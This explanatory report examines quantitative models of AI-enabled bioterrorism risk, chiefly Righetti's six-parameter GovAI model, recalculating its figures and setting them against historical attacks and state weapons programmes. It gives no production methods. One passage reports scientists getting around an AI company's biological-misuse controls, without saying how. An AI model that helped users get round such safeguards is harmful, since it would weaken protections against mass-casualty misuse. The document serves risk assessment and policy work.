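# The evidence behind models of AI-enabled biological threats, and how society's capacity to respond enters them

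## What a biological threat model is and where AI enters it

A threat model sets out explicitly who could cause a harm, what steps they would take, how likely the harm is and what its consequences would be. A biological threat model does this for deliberate attacks with viruses, bacteria or toxins from living things. A 1972 international convention bans these weapons, and terrorists have very rarely used them. The models have drawn new attention because several AI companies now test their systems for biological knowledge and skills that an attacker could misuse. Scores on these tests have risen quickly, and someone has to judge what the scores mean for public safety.

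Specialists call such a test a capability evaluation. It may be a question set, a planning exercise or a trial with human users, and it measures what an AI system can do, not how much risk the system creates. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) asks how much more likely a major epidemic would become if a trial found that an AI system enabled an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates to produce an influenza virus. The trial alone can't answer this, because the answer also depends on how many such graduates there are, how many would ever wish to start an epidemic, how many of those the police would stop, and whether the virus would spread. An AI system's mark in a written exam is even weaker evidence about risk, because the exam involves no human user.

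### The chain from intent to harm

The missing pieces form a chain. The first link is the number of people with the skill, money and equipment to make a dangerous agent. Very few of them will ever want to attack, so the second link is the number of attempts per year. The third is whether an attempt succeeds, which requires the attacker to make the agent work, escape notice and release it. If the agent is contagious, the fourth is whether the release dies out or grows into an epidemic (take-off). The last is the number of deaths, which epidemiologists usually count as excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the epidemic.

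Each link lets through only a fraction of what reaches it, so a model multiplies the fractions together. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people could act, one in 10,000 of them tries in any year, a quarter of attempts succeed, and two in five successful attempts cause an epidemic. That gives about one epidemic a century. Doubling the number of people able to act makes it one every fifty years, and doubling the success rate as well makes it one every twenty-five. If nobody wants to attack, the rate stays at zero however many people are able to. Experts whom Righetti interviewed compared the existing defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. No single defence stops every attempt, and removing two can do much more damage than removing one.

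The links also affect one another. Righetti reports that epidemic terrorism's absence is usually explained by its technical difficulty, which is also part of why so few people try. An AI system that made the work easier might therefore raise both the number of people able to make an attempt and the number of attempts. A model that held attempts fixed would leave out the increase in attempts.

Other writers divide the chain into different steps, which matters little as long as they leave no part out. Righetti turns it into a six-part numerical model. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) call for analysing the whole chain rather than only testing AI models in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a sceptical review of the early evidence.

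### Uplift and baseline risk

Uplift is the gain in what a person can do with an AI system, compared with what the same person can do using other available tools. If someone can fix a washing machine in two hours with a repair video and in ninety minutes with a chatbot, the chatbot's uplift is half an hour. Comparing the chatbot with no help would overstate its uplift by including time the video already saves.

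"Uplift" is also used more loosely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in its section on cyber attacks, defines it as the boost in capability from AI, "or how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". For biology, capability and harm need to be kept separate because they are at opposite ends of the chain, and a person can become far more capable without anyone being harmed.

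Baseline risk is the risk that exists without the AI capability in question. How much the capability matters depends on both the baseline and how much the capability adds to it. A doubled risk may still be tiny if the baseline was tiny. Experts still dispute the baseline for bioterrorism, so two analysts who agree about what a chatbot can do may disagree about whether it is dangerous.

### Two routes for AI

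People arguing about "AI and bioweapons" often conflate two kinds of system. The first, large language models, is the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn mainly from text and answer in ordinary language. They could supply knowledge and help with planning, which would affect how many people could attempt an attack and what share of attempts succeed. Early sceptics replied that search engines already offered the same information. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risk, disagrees in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. He considers getting an assembled answer to a typed question very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing to find them.

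Finding the pieces is only part of the job, because biologists also rely heavily on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. The Cambridge researcher Lalitha Sundaram argues that instructions from a chatbot are unlikely to be enough to produce a usable weapon, although she thinks that more interactive teaching and laboratory automation might lower this barrier. Researchers can test whether this happens through experiments in a wet lab, where people do physical biological work rather than work on a computer.

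Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules or genomes. The best known, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Before 2020, working out the shape of a single protein took months or years in a laboratory. These tools might change what is possible because they could affect the properties of the agent itself, and therefore take-off and deaths. They are also hard to use. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and understood little of the result.

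The design tools are becoming more capable. A March 2025 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which Sundaram summarises, judged that current or near-term tools could help to design toxins and other single molecules, but that modifying pathogens or designing new viruses was beyond them. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the American policy institute, describes an experiment in which AI models designed entirely new viruses, which infect bacteria and not humans. The experiment makes that part of the National Academies' judgement out of date. The report also judged that a better design does not by itself remove the obstacles to making it in a laboratory, and the experiment does not change that.

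The two routes are also beginning to combine. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues point out in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that language models can already help users operate specialised biological models. When they wrote, no published study had measured how much this combination adds to the risk. A threat model that estimates each route separately and adds the results could underestimate the risk.

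AI could also affect other parts of the chain. Sundaram raises the possibility that AI-made propaganda would make biological weapons seem more useful or necessary, which would affect how often people attempt attacks, not how skilled they are. The same systems may help defenders by speeding up vaccine research and disease surveillance. A threat model should estimate the net effect, which is harder to measure than the attacker's gain alone.

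### More people, or a higher ceiling

AI could give more people a capability that experts already have, or it could increase the maximum harm that the most capable people can do. Language models fit the first description better and biological design tools fit the second, but only roughly, since a skilled team can use a chatbot too.

Righetti's analysis concerns the first effect. It covers "lone wolves", defined as individuals or groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. They are among the actors least likely to succeed today, so AI has the most room to improve their chances. The analysis excludes states, larger groups and most of the danger from a higher ceiling, so Righetti suggests reading the results as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems of a given capability.

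Experts see the more immediate risk in organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says that AI amplifies the expertise such organisations already have.

The disagreement is about whether skill or motive is scarcer. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year and that attacks remain extremely rare, so skill alone evidently produces few attackers. This is reassuring about trained biologists, but it is much weaker evidence about people who have the motive and lack the training. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries about this second group when he writes of AI giving intelligence to malicious but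 otherwise average people.

Developers' concerns have widened as their systems have improved. The safeguards on Anthropic's 2025 models dealt mostly with novices, people without specialist laboratory training, because tests showed that the models were well short of being able to give sophisticated users meaningful help with dangerous research. By September 2026 the company was describing its models as "approaching or exceeding expert performance at challenging scientific tasks" (quoted in McPhillips, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, CNN). At that level, the possibility that AI raises the ceiling on what skilled users can do also becomes a practical worry.

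### Contagious threats, and what a society can do about them

Anthrax bacteria and toxins such as ricin can kill the people they reach, but their victims do not infect others. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people in the United States. A threat model for such agents has no take-off link, and the death toll depends mainly on how many people the attacker exposes. Pannu and colleagues call these harms "self-limited" and want evaluations of AI models to prioritize capabilities that could lead to pandemics. They concede that this departs from ordinary biosafety practice, which pays more attention to lesser accidents because they are more common. Righetti also concentrates on contagious agents and counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. This definition includes the 2009 swine flu but not the anthrax letters.

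Whether an outbreak of a contagious agent grows depends first on the reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects. R0 is its value when nobody is immune and there are no control measures. An outbreak tends to grow if the reproduction number is above one and die out if it is below one. If the number is two, one case leads to two new cases, then four, then eight. If it is 0.5, an outbreak that starts with one person infects about two people in total on average, including the first.

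Doubling time is how long the number of infections takes to double during unchecked growth. If an outbreak starts with 100 infections and doubles every three days, it reaches about 100,000 after a month, and someone who detects it a week late finds roughly five times as many infections. The doubling time depends on the reproduction number and the interval between one infection and the next. With a reproduction number of 2 and an interval of five days, infections double every five days. If the reproduction number is 1.4 and the interval is the same, they take about ten days to double.

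The course of an outbreak depends on both the microbe and response capacity, which is a society's ability to limit an outbreak once it has begun, through containment, care, vaccines and treatments. Response capacity enters the chain at two points. It affects take-off, because early containment can end an outbreak while it is small, and it affects deaths, because care and vaccines change how many people become infected and how many of them die.

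Societal resilience is a society's ability to absorb a shock, keep essential services running and recover, and it includes response capacity. In the town with the fire, it also covers whether the neighbours have water and open shops the next morning, and how soon people rebuild. Officials do not always use the phrase this way. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, used it to mean social cohesion and listed the resilience of critical infrastructure separately, according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*.

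### The public record, and five kinds of evidence

As of December 2026, there is no publicly known biological attack in which AI helped the attacker. In the same speech, on 13 October 2026, McCallum described AI's potential to change the stakes on bioweapons as "not yet realised", though he gave this misuse more weight than any other. Asked about it afterwards, he distinguished between the chance that AI might help low-skilled people and the chance that it might generate new pathogens. *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, published that month by Homeland Security Newswire, reports no public evidence that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) has begun a weapons project or released a pathogen by itself.

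In 2025, police in India investigated an alleged plot whose suspects had consulted chatbots about ricin. Digi24 reports that it is unclear whether the answers helped them, and a suspect's use of a chatbot does not by itself show uplift. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists got around its controls while doing research of possible concern, and it counted about 35 such research efforts in 30 days of activity. The company could not establish that any of these people meant harm.

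A few years without an epidemic is only weak evidence that the risk is low. With the invented numbers used earlier, the chance of three years without one is 97% if epidemics occur once a century on average, and still 88% if they occur once every twenty-five years. Observing AI-enabled attacks can hardly distinguish the two rates, so modellers have to rely on five main kinds of indirect evidence.

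| Evidence | What it consists of | Links it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Past attacks | Histories of terrorist plots and state weapons programmes | People able to act, attempts, success |
| Tests and trials | Question sets, planning exercises, and experiments in which people work with or without AI | People able to act; part of success |
| Expert forecasts | Probability estimates from specialists and practised forecasters | Any link, above all those with no record to count |
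| Past outbreaks | Spread and excess deaths in natural epidemics and laboratory accidents | Take-off, deaths |
| Measures of preparedness | Ratings of a country's detection, health care and ability to respond | Take-off, deaths |

When there is no data on an event, analysts often use the rate from a reference class, a set of past events they judge similar enough. They can also use expert elicitation, a structured method of collecting probability estimates from specialists or forecasters. The evidence is most plentiful on what AI systems can do and how natural diseases spread. There is little evidence on attempts, only a few past plots and the opinions of people who have studied them, and better tests of AI models would not add to it. Experts can also set out the chain and still disagree. Righetti points to two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who used similar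 models and reached vastly different conclusions, though the models let readers see which inputs they disagree about.

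## A complete model, from the number of capable people to expected deaths

Righetti's model covers the whole chain, from the number of people who could make a dangerous virus to the number it would kill, and it is small enough to check on a pocket calculator. It deals with a single kind of attack, in which one to five people try to start an epidemic with a known virus. Six numbers go into it:

- how many people have the relevant education and enough money
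- what share of them could make the virus in a laboratory
- what share of those could also overcome practical obstacles, including the police
- what share of the people left would try in a given year
- how likely a release is to take off (more than 10,000 excess deaths)
- how many people die if it does

Multiplying all six gives expected deaths per year, averaged over good and bad years. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a million deaths counts as 1,000 expected deaths a year, even though in almost every year nobody dies.

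Training affects skill and perhaps motive, so Righetti makes separate estimates for people with doctorates in wet-lab biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else who could afford the equipment. The last two groups count as novices in the model.

### Where the six numbers come from

Most of the head count comes from official statistics. American universities award about 2,600 doctorates in relevant parts of biology and about 435,000 science degrees each year. Righetti multiplies these by the number of graduating classes still of working age, discounting older classes because they were smaller and skills fade. He keeps only people with enough savings to equip a laboratory, then multiplies the American figure by about 3.5 to estimate the worldwide one. This gives roughly 100,000 biologists, which he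 raised to 150,000 after comparing it with unpublished work by a consulting firm. His figures are 20 million for science graduates and 200 million for everyone else.

Laboratory success is much harder to estimate. When he wrote, Righetti knew of no public study measuring how well non-experts do in a wet lab, so he compared three indirect estimates. The 12 experts consulted by Rose and colleagues (2024), at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, gave highly skilled individuals a 55–75% chance of success and novices 0–5%. A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute implied about 11% for biologists and 1% for science graduates. Error rates from surgery and other technical work gave about 13% and 0.02%, which he used only as a rough check. He settled on 20% for biologists, 1% for science graduates and 0.05% for everyone else.

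These rates depend on how long people keep trying. Righetti infers that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort doubles, based on past terrorist plots, the survey and, as another rough check, studies of dieting and New Year's resolutions. About 8% of those who put in a month would last a year, but people who put in at least a year account for 63% of the successes that the survey implies for science graduates. Most novices now give up after three to six months, so an AI system would change the overall rate much more by helping them than by helping only the most persistent.

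He used other crimes to estimate how often people overcome practical obstacles. In one database of attempts to obtain unconventional weapons, 10 of the 48 individuals who sought biological agents got them. Two of 32 plots to assassinate an American president injured the target, which he takes as a lower bound, and 18 of 23 elaborate robberies succeeded, which he takes as an upper bound. His tables use success rates of 65% for biologists and 26% for both groups of novices. These rates apply to people who have already succeeded in the laboratory, who are therefore likely to be unusually able or determined.

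He has least hope of narrowing his estimate of the share of people who would try. He finds about two science graduates in 30 years whose plots suggest that they might have chosen an epidemic agent if they could, and converts this to 0.01 attempts per million people per year. Assassination attempts on American presidents run at about 0.1 per million, and he supposes that attempts at epidemic terrorism might be about as common. The Forecasting Research Institute's respondents gave much higher figures, up to 100 per million, but he suspects that some misread the question and treats their answers as a ceiling. His final rates are 0.3 per million for biologists, 0.03 for science graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. He gives biologists the highest rate because they are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed.

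To estimate the chance of take-off, Righetti multiplies a 40% chance that a known design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which he rounds up to 20%. These figures rest mainly on private conversations with experts, and he withholds some of the reasoning because it is sensitive. He bases the death toll of 2.5 million on records of natural epidemics.

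### The baseline by hand

The table multiplies the point values from the body of the report, first for today and then for a scenario in which AI gives laboratory and operational help.

| | Biologists | Science graduates | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with education and money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | |
| Today: laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.05% | |
| Today: get past practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% | |
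| Today: capable people | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 | 97,500 |
| Today: would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | |
| Today: chance of an attempt per year | 0.59% | 0.16% | 0.03% | 0.77% |
| With AI: laboratory success | 40% | 11% | 1% | |
| With AI: get past practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% | |
| With AI: capable people | 39,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 | 1,131,000 |
| With AI: would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 | |
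| With AI: chance of an attempt per year | 1.17% | 3.43% | 1.04% | 5.64% |

About 98,000 people today could carry out an attack, and the chance that at least one of them tries is about 0.8% a year. Multiplying this by the 20% chance that an attack takes off gives about a 0.15% chance of an epidemic each year, or one every 650 years on average. Biologists make up a fifth of the capable people but account for three quarters of the expected attempts.

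The 0.8% includes only attempts by people who are able to finish. If the same rates of trying applied to all 220 million people in the top row, there would be between two and three attempts a year, nearly all with no real chance of success. The public record contains far fewer. Capable people may be more inclined to try than others, the rates may be too high, or most attempts may stay secret. Righetti takes the last possibility seriously. He counts about eight public incidents involving ricin in the United States this century, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year there intend to use it.

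Righetti's summary tables mislabel the operational percentages as the share of people who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped". The text defines them as the share who get through, and he multiplies them that way. Anyone who repeated the calculation using the label would have biologists being stopped far more often than novices, and would get about 232,000 capable people. The text also mentions raising the novices' rate to 50%, although the table has 26%. Using 50% gives 170,000 capable people but raises the chance of an epidemic only to 0.19%, because novices contribute so little to today's risk.

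The report's headline figures come from a simulation that picks a random value for each parameter from a range Righetti considers plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The median results are 89,000 capable people, a 0.15% chance of an epidemic and 2,000 deaths a year, whereas multiplying the point values gives about 3,800 deaths. Much of the gap arises because the point value of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic is an average, raised by a few enormous epidemics. Under the kind of distribution he uses, half of the simulated epidemics would kill fewer than about a million people. Righetti calls the 2,000 figure "expected deaths", but it is a median, and the average of the simulated results would be higher.

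### What AI adds, and how much of it is assumed

The AI scenario supposes two research results. In the influenza trial mentioned earlier, AI raises science graduates' success rate within three months from 1% to 11%. In a separate exercise, science graduates with AI write attack plans that official judges rate 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory". By comparison, teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 RAND study.

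Righetti puts the 11% directly into the model and makes three further changes by judgement. He doubles biologists' laboratory success rate to 40%, since a system that helps novices might help them too, and sets everyone else's at 1%. He also doubles the share of novices who would try, because easier work may attract more attempts. He leaves the operational rates unchanged, even though the planning exercise is half of the scenario's definition. AI planning help should raise those rates, but novices who succeed in the laboratory with AI would be less exceptional than those who succeed without it, and he assumes the two effects roughly cancel.

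Calculating by hand gives about 1.1 million capable people, a 5.6% chance of an attempt each year and a 1.1% chance of an epidemic. The simulation gives 981,000 capable people and a 1.05% chance of an epidemic. Expected deaths are about 28,000 in the hand calculation and 14,000 in the simulation. GovAI's web page for the report gives lower figures, with the annual chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 expected deaths.

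Making the changes one at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Changes so far | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% | 0.47% |
| Biologists' laboratory success doubles | 0.58% |
| Everyone else's laboratory success rises to 1% | 0.68% |
| Novices become twice as likely to try | 1.13% |

The trial would measure only the rise in science graduates' success, which triples the risk. About two fifths of the final figure depends on the assumption that novices also become twice as likely to try, and without that assumption the chance is about 0.7%. A laboratory trial can't test the assumption because its participants have no wish to attack anyone.

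Doubling novices' willingness matters so much because it multiplies a number that has already grown. If novices became twice as willing today, without any AI help in the laboratory, the risk would rise only from 0.15% to 0.19%. Righetti's own sensitivity tests show the same effect on a larger scale. Median deaths stay below 10,000 a year if science graduates' laboratory success alone rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if their rate of trying alone rises to one per million. If both rise, median deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

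The rate that he doubles is itself uncertain. In the body of the report, he puts it at 0.03 per million for science graduates, or about one person in 33 million each year. In an appendix, he averages two methods to get one in a billion, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. Using the appendix figure for both novice rates, and doubling it as before, would lower the chance of an epidemic with AI help from 1.1% a year to about 0.3%. Most of the remaining risk would come from biologists, many of whom could already do the work.

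In another scenario, AI also helps to find a virus likely to spread as COVID-19 did. Righetti raises the chance of take-off to 30% and the average death toll to 10 million. The number of capable people and their willingness stay the same, so in the simulation the chance of an epidemic rises only to 1.3% a year, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year. Calculating by hand gives 1.7% and about 169,000. The gap between the two results widens because the range for the death toll now extends to 100 million, which raises an average much more than a median.

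### Where society's response enters

None of the six parameters measures how well a society responds to an outbreak. The parameter for practical obstacles includes police work, but hospitals, vaccines and public health agencies have no separate parameter. Part of their effect is included in the 80% chance that a suitable virus spreads after release, because Righetti counts only spread that occurs despite countermeasures such as quarantine. Some of the experts he consulted pointed out that governments had kept Ebola from going global, while others cited COVID-19 as evidence that containment remains difficult.

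If better containment cut the 80% to 40%, the model would give half as many epidemics and half as many deaths. If containment never worked, the 80% would become 100%, and both would rise by only a quarter. The chosen value assumes that countermeasures at this stage usually fail. The model also uses the same value everywhere, whether the release happens in a city with good laboratories and hospitals or in one with neither.

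The rest of society's effect is in the death toll. Righetti's sources for it include a history of epidemics since 1600 and a study of the influenza pandemics of the twentieth century. Vaccines and intensive care existed during COVID-19 but not in the 1600s, so an average of death tolls across these periods reflects a mix of past responses that nobody has separated out. To estimate how many lives a faster vaccine would save, someone using the model would have to decide how far to lower the 2.5 million figure, because no single input captures the vaccine's effect.

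Changing the two numbers separately can also mislead. The death toll per epidemic is an average over outbreaks that kill more than 10,000 people. If better containment stopped mainly the milder of these outbreaks, the average for the rest would be higher, even though fewer people died overall.

### How uncertain the results are

Righetti gives each result a 90% credible interval, a range that he thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. In March and April 2025, he also asked eleven reviewers for their own estimates. Six were specialists, chosen partly because their published views differed, and five were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of prediction. The table gives the central estimates, with the intervals in brackets. The reviewers' figures are medians of their individual answers.

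| | Righetti | Six specialists | All eleven reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic per year, today | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
| Epidemic per year, with AI | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Deaths per year, today | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| Deaths per year, with AI | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

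Righetti concludes that the reviewers' medians are similar to his, which is fair given how wide the intervals are. The estimates differ more on how many deaths AI adds. His median rises by 12,000 deaths a year, the reviewers' by 6,000 and the specialists' by 2,000. Subtracting one median from another is crude, but the specialists also expected the number of capable people to grow less, from 75,000 to 350,000, while he expects it to grow elevenfold.

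The reviewers' agreement is also not fully independent, because they read a draft with his reasoning and estimates before giving their own. He accepts that this may have anchored them and sees it as a trade-off for giving them detailed information. The reviewers still differed widely, and in several cases one reviewer's interval did not overlap with another's. Four thought that people with technical degrees are less likely to turn to terrorism, and two argued the opposite. Several thought that trained biologists would cause far more deaths than novices, whereas the model uses the same death toll for every group.

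The dispute about biologists affects the estimated effect of AI as well as the baseline. An error in the death toll or the chance of take-off cancels out when one compares the world with AI to the world without it, because both calculations use the same value, but an error in the rate at which biologists try does not. Righetti's interval for that rate runs from 0.03 to 3 per million. At the top of the range, biologists account for most of the risk with or without AI, and the AI scenario multiplies the chance of an epidemic by less than three. At the bottom, novices account for most of the risk, and the scenario multiplies the chance by about 19. His headline sevenfold increase is the result for the middle of the range.

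### Attackers who adapt

Some risk analysts object to giving terrorists' decisions fixed probabilities. In its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism, the US Department of Homeland Security gave a probability to each branch in a long sequence of events, including branches where a terrorist chooses a weapon or a target. The National Academies' review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), argued that an intelligent attacker's choices are not random events like the failure of a valve, because attackers look at the defences and pick a way round them. It recommended modelling those choices directly and advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults.

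Suppose experts say that a burglar has a 70% chance of choosing the front door, and the owner fits a strong lock to it. In a model with fixed probabilities, the lock would prevent 70% of burglaries. If the burglar sees the lock and goes round to the back, the true benefit is much smaller. Similarly, if one AI company blocked dangerous questions, some would-be attackers might move to another company's system.

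In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the use of probabilities, arguing that a probability can describe what the defender doesn't know about an attacker's choice without implying that the attacker chooses at random. They saw such methods as one of several tools for a new and difficult problem. Brown and Cox (2011) disagreed in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. They argued that attackers may have information that the defender's experts lack, so even well-judged probabilities can lead the defender to choose the wrong defence.

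The objection is weakest against the baseline in Righetti's model. He takes the rate of trying mostly from past behaviour, which already reflects how attackers responded to today's obstacles. He also cites work suggesting that terrorists are often not very strategic, so a model that assumes a perfectly calculating enemy could be wrong in the other direction. The objection is much stronger against the comparison with AI, because AI changes the obstacles and people may respond. He allows for this by doubling the rate at which novices try, but he has no data to support the factor of two. A factor of one would make the chance of an epidemic 0.7% a year, and a factor of five would make it about 2.5%. He suggests that later models could calculate willingness from the chance of success, which is close to what the National Academies' committee wanted.

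In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) offer a more general way to handle such changes. They break a risk into scenarios by attacker, target and method. For each scenario they estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at every step and the damage. They start with values for a world with little or no AI. Experts then estimate, as ranges, how each value would change if an AI system reached a given result on a measurable indicator, such as a benchmark. The experts revise their estimates in a structured process, and a simulation combines them.

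The core calculation is the same as in Righetti's model. The main difference is that he works out what one imagined trial result would mean, while Murray and colleagues want a rule that turns any benchmark score into a risk estimate and can be reused for new AI systems. Their method also makes attempts per attacker a separate input, so experts can estimate how attackers would respond to better AI and others can challenge the figure, though the experts must still supply that figure themselves. A benchmark score is less direct evidence of risk than a trial with human users, so the rule needs an extra step of judgement.

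So far Murray and colleagues have tested the method on cyber attacks, which happen often enough to check a forecast. If a model predicts ten times the damage and the damage does not rise, the modellers know the model needs fixing. They point out that biological forecasts can also be checked, because the lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the risk. That limit is loose, since thirty years without a deliberate epidemic would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a chance above about 10% a year, which is roughly nine times the figure for the AI scenario.

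## What past biological attacks and weapons programmes show

No terrorist is known to have started an epidemic. Modellers must therefore estimate how often people try, and why they fail, from attacks with agents that spread poorly or not at all between people, and from the weapons programmes of a few governments. These cases are few and differ greatly, so the estimates depend heavily on which ones a modeller counts.

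### The attackers and the state programmes

In 1984, leaders of the Rajneeshees, a religious movement with a commune in Oregon, contaminated food in local restaurants, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election. The attack made 751 people ill and killed nobody. The commune had money, thousands of members and its own medical staff, but mass killing would not have helped its leaders win the election.

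Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, wanted to kill people on a mass scale. Righetti cites estimates that it spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, out of a fortune of between $500 million and $2 billion. It had many scientists and engineers as members. After several failed attempts to make biological weapons, it turned to sarin, a chemical nerve agent, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* puts the deaths at 13, Transformer at 14. Specialists in biological risk cite the attack as a worrying precedent in the Irish Times article, but the deaths are evidence about chemical weapons. Aum's biological work shows that a rich and determined group with trained members can fail.

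The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had spent much of his career studying anthrax at a US Army laboratory, sent them alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court has tested the evidence. If the FBI is right, the attacker had no fortune and no organisation helping him, but his job had given him years of experience with anthrax and a working laboratory.

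Governments have spent far more. Righetti quotes estimates of $35 billion for the Soviet programme, $700 million for the American one, $80 million for Iraq's and $30 million for South Africa's. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and continued in secret for about two decades after the 1972 ban. Its best-known victims were the more than 60 Soviet citizens who died when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Rhodesia's much smaller chemical and biological programme killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s. Higher spending evidently did not lead to more deaths, partly because most governments that built these weapons never used them.

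Aum's $60 million falls between the budgets of the South African and Iraqi weapons programmes. The comparison is rough because Aum's figure includes chemical weapons, but a lack of money was probably not what stopped the cult.

### Whether skill was the obstacle

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives a different explanation in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She argues that the work depends on tacit knowledge, much of which belongs to teams more than to individuals. A government or a cult can buy equipment, recruit scientists and still fail, because the recruits have never solved this problem together, and secrecy and poor management stop them learning from one another. James Revill and Catherine Jefferson, in a 2014 paper on tacit knowledge and biological weapons, also stress laboratory practice, where newcomers may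 need weeks to master one basic technique. If this is right, an AI system that supplied perfect written instructions would remove only a small part of the difficulty.

The usual objection is that many of the cases date from the 1980s and 1990s. Since then, suppliers have simplified procedures and turned some skilled tasks into kits, and universities and hobbyists have put courses and videos online, so a group with Aum's resources might do better today. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed answered that new students still need months to carry out standard procedures, even with a supervisor beside them. Others pointed out that talent varies and some beginners learn very fast.

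His interviewees disagreed widely. At the extremes, some thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to recreate a known virus outside their own specialism, while others thought that most novices could do it with online resources. In a 2018 study, the National Academies judged the work difficult but possible for an individual with fairly common laboratory skills. Revill and Jefferson describe the ease with which individuals could do such work as "contested".

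Past cases can't settle whether a lack of skill is what stopped attackers, because each failure has several possible causes. Aum may have lacked skilled people, or it may have had them and managed them badly. A chatbot that coaches users through practical problems might help with a lack of skill but not with bad management. State programmes are also an imperfect guide to what one person could do, since they had to produce large stocks that soldiers could store and deliver, while a lone attacker would have to work without a team. Trials that put novices in a laboratory test the role of skill more directly than any of these cases.

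### From a handful of cases to a rate

Researchers at the University of Maryland keep a database of attempts by terrorists and other violent groups to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By Righetti's count, it lists 581 attempts, of which 263 succeeded. Of the 130 attempts to obtain biological agents, 26 succeeded, or one in five, compared with just over half of the other attempts. Seth Carus, a historian of bioterrorism, found 14 twentieth-century cases of terrorists interested in biological weapons. In eight of them (57%), the terrorists acquired an agent, nearly three times the rate for biological agents in the Maryland database. In both counts, "success" means obtaining an agent, which falls far short of killing anyone with it.

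A modeller turns a count of attempts into a rate by dividing it by person-years, the number of people who might have tried multiplied by the number of years. The Maryland database has 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about half of whom seem to have had a science degree. None of them was trying to start an epidemic, so Righetti relied on judgements about which past plotters might have started one if they could. He took his count of two science graduates in 30 years from a database built by the researcher Rose Hadshar, and divided it by 200 million person-years to get a rate of 0.01 per million person-years.

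Both the number of cases and the number of person-years in that calculation are uncertain. If all six or seven of the Maryland plotters with science degrees counted, the rate would be about 0.03. Even if two is the right count, it is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere between about 0.001 and 0.04. Two hundred million person-years over 30 years means fewer than 7 million people, which is close to his figure for American science graduates. His model has 20 million science graduates worldwide, and using that figure lowers the rate to about 0.003.

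Righetti also tried other reference classes.

| Reference class | Attempts per million people per year | How he treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Science graduates whose plots suggest they might have chosen an epidemic | 0.01 | One of his two main estimates |
| Plots to assassinate American presidents | 0.1 | The other main estimate |
| People with beliefs that might justify an epidemic, times the share of extremists who act violently | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Lower bound |
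| Forecasters' answers about science graduates | 0.01 to 100 | Upper bound |

The two main estimates differ by a factor of ten. If AI left a million people able to carry out an attack, roughly as in his AI scenario, a rate of 0.01 would mean one attempt a century and a rate of 0.1 would mean one a decade.

The assassination figure is hard to reconstruct. Righetti gives it as 32 plots in 400 million person-years, but Americans have lived roughly 20 billion person-years since the Second World War. Over the whole population, 32 plots come to about 0.002 per million person-years, some fifty times less than the rate in the table. The 400 million must therefore refer to a much smaller group than the American public. A rate borrowed from another crime is only meaningful if the modeller counts potential attackers the same way for both.

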